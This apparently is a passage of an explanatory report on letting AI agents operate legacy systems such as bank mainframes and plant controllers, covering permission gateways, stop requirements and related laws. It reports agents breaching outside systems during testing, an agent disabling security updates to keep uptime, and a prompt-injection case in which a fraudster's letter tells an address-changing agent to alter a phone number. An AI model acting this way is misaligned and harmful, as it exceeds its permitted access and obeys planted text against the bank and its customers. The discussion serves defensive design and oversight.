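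The usual way to check a translation makes this more likely. Testers give the old and new programs the same inputs, perhaps 10,000 past requests, and look for differences in the results. This is a good way to find arithmetic mistakes, but it counts any change from the old program's behaviour as an error. The Java version passes with its shared account still in place. If a programmer improves it by requiring a separate ID for each caller, it rejects all 10,000 requests and fails the test.

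The bank can avoid this problem by making the changes one at a time. It first translates the program faithfully and compares the results with the old program's. Then it changes the permission rule and runs a different set of tests, including requests that the new program should refuse. Defra's method lets a reviewer remove the shared account earlier, by deleting it from the requirements document before the AI builds anything.

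Translation can also lose a permission check. On a mainframe, the security manager checks a user's permission before the COBOL program starts, so the program may contain no check of its own. If the bank translates only the program and runs it on a new server, it has to recreate the check there. Otherwise anyone who can reach the server can run the program and issue refunds. Comparing the two versions on past requests would not reveal the missing check either, because the mainframe had already rejected unauthorized requests before they reached the program.

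### Access control on a cloud platform

A platform designed with agents in mind can have much finer controls. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft uses for agents that help run the network in hundreds of data centres. Every tool call goes through five layers of permission, any of which can block it.

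| Layer | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the caller may use the platform at all | The caller must belong to a security group |
| Tool | Which services the agent may use | The network map, but not the service that reaches devices |
| Function | Which operations it may request | Read a device's details, but not update its configuration |
| Parameter | Which values it may enter | No environment whose name begins with "prod" |
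| Context | The circumstances of the request | Only during an active incident, and for no more than ten devices |

A mainframe that checks user IDs against transactions can do roughly what the first three layers do. The fourth layer needs clearly labeled inputs, and the fifth needs the agent's reason for making the request, which old systems rarely record.

Each request also carries two identities, one for the agent and one for the person it is working for, much like the link user ID and the caller's ID on a mainframe. The agent can do only what both identities are allowed to do, and the records include both.

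Agents cannot change the core platform or the network devices. When an agent finds a fault that needs such a change, it requests a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance. Several people must also approve any change to production systems, and an agent cannot start the approval process.

Malik and colleagues report that over eight months the system governed more than 20 agents, which together carried out about 450 operations a day. The system recorded no unauthorised writes and blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. It also wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one to two a day. Checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% took no more than 8.1 milliseconds. Nobody would notice that delay when changing an address.

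These are good results, but they come from Microsoft employees evaluating their own system. The figure of zero unauthorised writes is also less impressive than it sounds, because the agents were not allowed to write to the most sensitive systems. A write counts as unauthorised only if it breaks a rule, so the figure leaves out any mistaken change that the rules allowed and any playbook that an agent requested for the wrong reason. The paper does not explain how the team would have found a write that bypassed the checks. It lists other limits, including that the person behind a request needs an active session, which makes it harder to use agents for faults at night.

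The design is also weaker support for replacing old systems than it first appears. Its checks run before a tool call reaches the service, and agents can reach network devices only through a proxy, a kind of gateway, so Microsoft did not need every device to handle five layers of permission. A bank could put similar checks in front of a mainframe if someone first gave the mainframe's transactions clear names and labelled inputs, and closed the other routes to it.

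### Replace, add a gateway or leave alone

The owner of an old system has three basic choices. The times for a gateway are rough estimates because they depend on how many operations the agent needs and how well anyone understands the old system.

| Route | Time before an agent can start | Main risks | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the system | Usually years | A late or failed move, and permissions that change on the way | Potentially every control, on every route into the system |
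| Add a gateway | Probably weeks or months | Routes around the gateway, and an attacker taking it over | Identity, expiry, limits and logs, but only for requests that pass through it |
| Leave it alone, without an agent | No agent | Existing weaknesses remain, and staff may connect an agent anyway | None |

Adding a gateway risks much less than replacing the old system. If a gateway built only for agents breaks, the agents stop, but staff can keep using the old system. When TSB's replacement broke, customers and branches had nothing else to use. A gateway is therefore usually the better first step for an organisation that wants to modernise only so that it can use agents.

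Some problems can only be fixed by replacing the system, though. One of GAO's 11 systems, at the Environmental Protection Agency, has obsolete hardware with security weaknesses that the agency can't fix without modernising. A gateway in front of the system would control the agent, but an attacker who got in another way could still exploit those weaknesses. A gateway also can't stop an overnight job if the old system has no command for stopping it. Plant owners expect equipment to last for decades, so they may have to live with such gaps until the next major overhaul.

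The owner can also add a gateway first and then replace the system behind it one operation at a time. Suppose a bank's gateway offers "view customer" and "change address". The bank builds "view customer" on the new system, and the gateway sends 1% of those requests there, while the agent makes the same tool call as before. If the answers are wrong, the bank can send the requests back to the old system within minutes, which TSB could not do.

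This is harder for operations that change data, because both systems then need the same up-to-date address. The bank has to keep two sets of records and permissions consistent, perhaps for years. TSB rejected a more gradual move partly because of the cost and partly because customers might no longer have been able to see all their accounts in one place. A bank moving gradually also risks stopping halfway, because the gateway makes the old system easier to keep using.

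Leaving a system alone makes sense if its owner will soon retire it or has little work for an agent to do. The owner still has to keep agents out, because an employee who can log in to the old system can let an agent on the same computer operate it through the screen. The owner may need to block the agent software or restrict the employee's account.

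## Rules and arguments on where agents may operate

An owner who keeps agents away from an old system is following security agencies' published advice to limit where agents work, but very little law requires this. Some of the binding rules don't apply yet, and others require the owner only to write a policy, which doesn't help if the system can't identify an agent or stop a job.

### Two sets of official advice

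The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies are the most restrictive, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They do not define "low-risk", but they tell organisations to classify each of an agent's actions by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed.

The agencies' guidance is not fully consistent about that limit. It explains how people should approve an agent's high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take. Its conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that they may later move on to riskier ones. The agencies probably mean the limit to last until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest dropping a low-value repetitive process altogether, an option that automation enthusiasts tend to overlook.

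On a strict reading, the limit rules out the bank's address-changing agent, because changing an address is hard to describe as "non-sensitive". An address is personal data, and a thief may change one to intercept a new bank card.

For industrial plants, the December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC sets different limits for different kinds of work:

- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they are not reliable enough and can invent plausible falsehoods.
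- Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.
- For analysis, the plant should push data out to the AI system and give it no lasting connection back in.

"Safety" here means physical safety. An agent that picks the cheapest hours to run a pump is arguably not making a safety decision, but it is controlling equipment, so a person should be involved. When AI only makes recommendations, the plant can review them under its existing procedure for changes.

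Both documents are advice, and the December guidance states that any action an owner takes under it is voluntary. An insurer or court might still ask an owner why it ignored the advice.

### The EU's stop requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

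This requirement is binding, but the EU has postponed it. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the EU already regulates.

The delay is partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so suppliers have no official standard for designing a stop button. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the delay is equally unhelpful to an owner who wants a tested stop button.

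Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that sets the level of a waterworks tank could qualify if its failure would endanger people. The annex does not list changing a bank customer's address.

Even where Article 14 applies, halting the AI may not be enough. The supplier can build a button that stops its own AI, but it usually can't stop the pump's controller from continuing to use a wrong setpoint the AI has already sent. The EU's trading rules handle this better because they also cover orders that an algorithm has already sent.

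### Montana's policy and California's controls

Montana has a law in force, but it requires much less. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits the state's power to restrict how people own and use computers. One section requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by AI to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator develops this policy "after deploying the system", so an agent could be changing settings before anyone has written down the risks. An operator can comply by using a plan it prepared under federal requirements. The act contains no penalty for failing to write a policy.

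The bill originally went much further, but legislators removed the additional requirements before passing it. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the earlier version required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and do a yearly test of a fallback for running the facility without AI. For a waterworks, these requirements would have been more useful than a stop button, because somebody would have had to take over the pump as well as halt the agent.

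The act's scope is also unclear. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but never defines that term. It exempts systems for narrow procedural tasks and some software that gives information or recommendations in ordinary language. An agent that recommends a setpoint for an operator to enter might be exempt, but one that writes the setpoint to the controller probably would not.

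Other states have considered similar laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill approved by a House committee, would also require only a policy, either before deployment or within a reasonable time afterwards. Both texts refer to "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

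CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026) summarises a California bill that would require electricity and gas utilities to let qualified staff override automated decisions, run high-risk systems in a staging mode before full use, and report certain failures within 24 hours, including any that cut off more than 500 customers. An analysis for the California Senate adds that a person would have to approve what a high-risk system produces, and lists changes to set points and valves among the control-room actions the bill covers.

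The other bill, SB 833, would require state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the AI in real time and approve its plans and actions, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025).

| Document | Does it bind? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance, May 2026 | No | Low-risk tasks only, with many controls |
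| Guidance on AI in plants, December 2025 | No | No safety decisions by language models, and a person involved in active control |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A control: a way to stop high-risk AI |
| Montana's 2025 act | Yes, now | A policy |
| Ohio's bill | Not unless enacted | A policy |
| California's SB 1011 | Not unless enacted | Controls: override, and approval by a person |
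| California's SB 833 | No; held in committee | Controls: live monitoring, and approval by a person |

Congress has not filled the gap. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI capable of "catastrophic harm". An overflowing tank would probably not count as such harm. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

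### The case for keeping agents out

Since the law leaves most of these decisions to owners, the reasons behind the advice matter more than its legal status. The restrictive case goes roughly like this:

1. Agents sometimes act in ways nobody intended.
2. Certain controls keep the resulting harm tolerable.
3. Some old systems cannot support those controls.
4. Substitutes placed around those systems do not close the gap.
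5. So agents should not take consequential actions on those systems.

Plenty of evidence shows that agents act in unintended ways. Besides the false police tip and the visa applications from Anthropic's models, Lau and colleagues report that AI companies disclosed new incidents in September in which agents breached outside systems during testing. According to Law360, the sponsors of the July bill cited a case in which OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. We can't calculate a rate from these cases because nobody has published how many comparable tasks went normally, but the argument depends only on agents sometimes acting in unintended ways.

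An agent can do harm without malfunctioning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts, so a successful trial is limited evidence of how it will act on the next run.

There is much less evidence that the controls keep harm tolerable. The accelerator laboratories have not reported how often their checks stopped a wrong setting, and Microsoft's good results come from its own employees. Unlike approval by a busy clerk, a cap on payments does limit the loss to a sum that anyone can calculate.

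*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for doubt. It applies to AI a safety engineering method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the six agencies also recommend for agents. The engineer lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for commands that would be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can cause harm even when every component works as intended. At the waterworks, the agent might correctly follow an instruction to save electricity and the gateway might correctly pass a low setpoint, yet the town could still run short of water during a fire, a risk that checking each control separately would not reveal.

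If the controls don't keep harm tolerable, agents would have to stay away from consequential actions on new systems too, which is a broader conclusion than the argument's supporters want.

Some old systems cannot support the controls, though fewer than it might appear. A controller that accepts anonymous twelve-byte commands cannot tell an agent from an operator, but a bank's mainframe with current software can if administrators set it up properly.

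The argument therefore depends mostly on whether substitutes close the gap. A one-way data link closes it completely for an agent that only reads. A gateway that checks register numbers and values works reasonably well for a few simple commands. No gateway helps with an overnight job that has no stop command, or with a rented core system whose provider won't give the agent an identity. The argument can justify banning a particular action on a particular system, but not a general ban.

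It also has an unstated premise, that leaving the work to people does less harm. This is often true, but owners should check it.

### Clerks, agents and shared mistakes

One objection to keeping agents off these systems is that people already work on them under weak controls. Control-room staff share passwords, and the Treasury gave one engineer broader access than anyone had before him. If an owner lets people work this way, refusing an agent seems inconsistent.

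Speed is part of the answer. A clerk might change 50 addresses a day, whereas an agent that makes one change a second can change 50 in under a minute. A supervisor who reviews the work each evening can contain the clerk's mistakes but not the agent's.

Scale and shared errors matter even if the agent is no more careless than a person. Suppose a bank has 200 clerks who each change 50 addresses a day, or 10,000 in total. Each day, each clerk has a 1 in 200 chance of misunderstanding a form and getting all of that day's changes wrong. On average, one clerk does this each day, and the bank has 50 wrong addresses to correct.

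Now suppose one AI model does all the work and has the same 1 in 200 chance of misunderstanding the form each day. The average is still 50 wrong addresses a day, but the errors come 10,000 at a time, about once every 200 days. A bank can routinely correct 50 addresses, but it would probably post many cards and statements to the wrong homes before it finished correcting 10,000.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents check each other's work. This should catch random errors, but two copies of the same model may well misread a form in the same way. A simple rule, such as refusing an address whose postcode and town don't match, is less likely to fail in the same cases as the model.

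Updating a model can also change all the agents that use it at the same time, whereas a bank replaces its clerks gradually and rarely has to reassess them all together. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls whenever it updates a model, connects a new tool, changes a prompt or widens an agent's mandate.

The last difference is exposure to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text the agent reads to do its job. In the address job, the agent reads a letter from somebody outside the bank. A fraudster could add a line telling it to change the telephone number too, so that the bank's security calls go to the fraudster. Clerks also fall for tricks, but a letter that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the others. The fraudster may also be able to buy access to the same model and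 test letters on it first.

The objection holds where an owner can remove most of these differences. A gateway could limit the agent to 50 address changes a day and accept only the address field, which would limit the damage a planted instruction could do. The agent would then be about as dangerous as one clerk, but it would also do only one clerk's work. The objection also shows that an unguarded maintenance login needs fixing whether or not the owner connects an agent, because people can misuse it too.

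### Gateways, retiring experts and the age of the system

A good gateway is often enough, provided that the worst request it would allow is still tolerable. It is not enough when the old system can turn one valid request into thousands, as Knight Capital's router did. A gateway also can't check facts it doesn't have, so it can confirm that an address is properly formatted, but not that the customer has moved.

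Keeping agents out also has drawbacks, particularly where experienced staff are about to retire. If the only programmer who understands a benefits system leaves next year, the realistic alternative to an agent may be a newcomer with no documentation, or a growing backlog of claims. The system's owner should compare the agent with those alternatives rather than with the departing expert.

However, the expert's departure removes the person best able to notice the agent's mistakes. Approval by someone who doesn't understand the system provides very little protection. Heavy reliance on agents could also erode the skills of the staff who remain. The objection therefore supports using agents early and mainly for reading. An agent can draft explanations of old code or summarise thirty years of fault reports while the expert is still there to correct them. The objection is a much weaker argument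 for letting an agent run the system after the expert has gone.

The best objection is that risk depends on the action, not the system's age. Reading a tank's level from a forty-year-old controller through a one-way link is safer than sending instant payments from a payment system installed last month. The OCC's advice to bank examiners is based on the same idea.

This objection is mostly right. A system's age matters only when it removes something the owner needs, such as a separate login or a command that stops a job. Even then, it may affect only some actions. If an old program displays and edits customer records in a single transaction, reading them is riskier than it should be, but an agent can avoid the problem by reading a nightly copy. The restrictive argument is more defensible if it concludes that an agent should not take a consequential action when the controls for that action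 are missing and nothing adequate replaces them.

### Four questions and three tasks

Four questions help an owner apply that conclusion:

- Is the gateway the only path to the system for this agent?
- Can somebody undo the action?
- Is there a safe way to stop partway through?
- Can the owner tell afterwards that the agent did it?

An owner can sometimes let an agent take an action that can't be undone, either by having a person approve it first or by delaying its effects. But if the agent can reach the system without going through the gateway, the owner can't rely on any safeguard that depends on the gateway. The owner also needs a record of who or what made each change. Without one, an owner who discovers a fault can't tell which of the day's 10,000 changes to reverse.

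| Question | Summarise exported maintenance data | Change a customer's address | Alter a plant setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only path? | Yes, with a one-way export | Achievable on a bank's own mainframe, doubtful on a rented core | Only if the plant closes off the agent's other routes |
| Undo? | Yes, except for leaked data | The record, but not a card already in the post | The setting, but often not its physical effects |
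| Safe stop? | Yes | Usually, between one change and the next | Depends on the process |
| Attribution? | Yes | Yes, if the agent has its own identity | In the gateway's log, but not on an old controller |

**Summarising exported maintenance data** is a suitable task for an agent at almost any plant, because engineers can read the records themselves if the agent stops. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a fictional example of a similar use, in which an AI system tries to predict a generator's failures 30 days ahead. The owner hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and identifies replacing equipment too early as the risk.

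A missed warning could be worse. If a summary leaves out a report of a vibrating bearing, and staff have stopped reading the originals, the generator may fail unexpectedly. The plant should therefore keep its alarms and scheduled inspections. Staff who cancel an inspection because a summary mentioned no problems are in effect leaving a safety decision to the language model.

CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents are valuable to attackers, so the plant can leave them out of the export. It can also run the agent without email or internet access. An instruction hidden in a technician's notes could then spoil the summary but could not make the agent send the data anywhere.

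Whether an agent may **change a customer's address** depends on the bank. A large bank with its own mainframe can give the agent a separate identity, permission for one operation and no other route to the records. These limits don't cover what happens after the change, so the bank could also hold any new card for five working days and notify the customer at the old address and by telephone. An error would then be fairly easy to reverse, because nothing valuable would have left the bank.

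The bank also has to establish that the customer asked for the change. The agent can't determine this from a letter, so the customer should confirm the request separately, perhaps in the bank's app, before the agent receives it. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, described to Daly a signed credential showing that an identified person had authorised an agent to do particular things. He was discussing customers' own agents, but a bank could ask for similar proof before its agent changes a record.

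With these safeguards, the six agencies' limit looks too strict for the large bank. It is about right for a small bank whose agent has to work through terminal screens under a shared login. At the small bank, the agent can fill in the form, and a clerk can check it against the customer's request and submit it under the clerk's own name.

Changing a plant setting needs the most caution. An operator can restore a tank's setpoint within seconds, but can't undo a spill that the wrong setting has already caused. The tank fills slowly enough for staff to react, but pipe pressure can become dangerous much faster. The agent should normally recommend a setting and leave an operator to enter it, as the December 2025 guidance implies.

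An exception is reasonable when every setting the agent can choose is safe for as long as it could last. The tank's permitted range of 50 to 350 centimetres prevents an overflow, but a level of 50 might leave too little water to fight a fire. Engineers would need to set a narrower range for an agent that works without approval, perhaps 200 to 350, and limit how often it can change the setpoint. If the water is at 300 and the agent switches the setpoint between 200 and 350 every minute, the pump starts 30 times an hour, which could burn out its motor.

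The controller should enforce both limits itself. If the plant also has the fallback setpoint and the separate high-level switch, the agent's mistakes would mostly waste electricity. For a pump that cools a reactor, engineers may find no range that is always safe. In that case, the agent should only advise.
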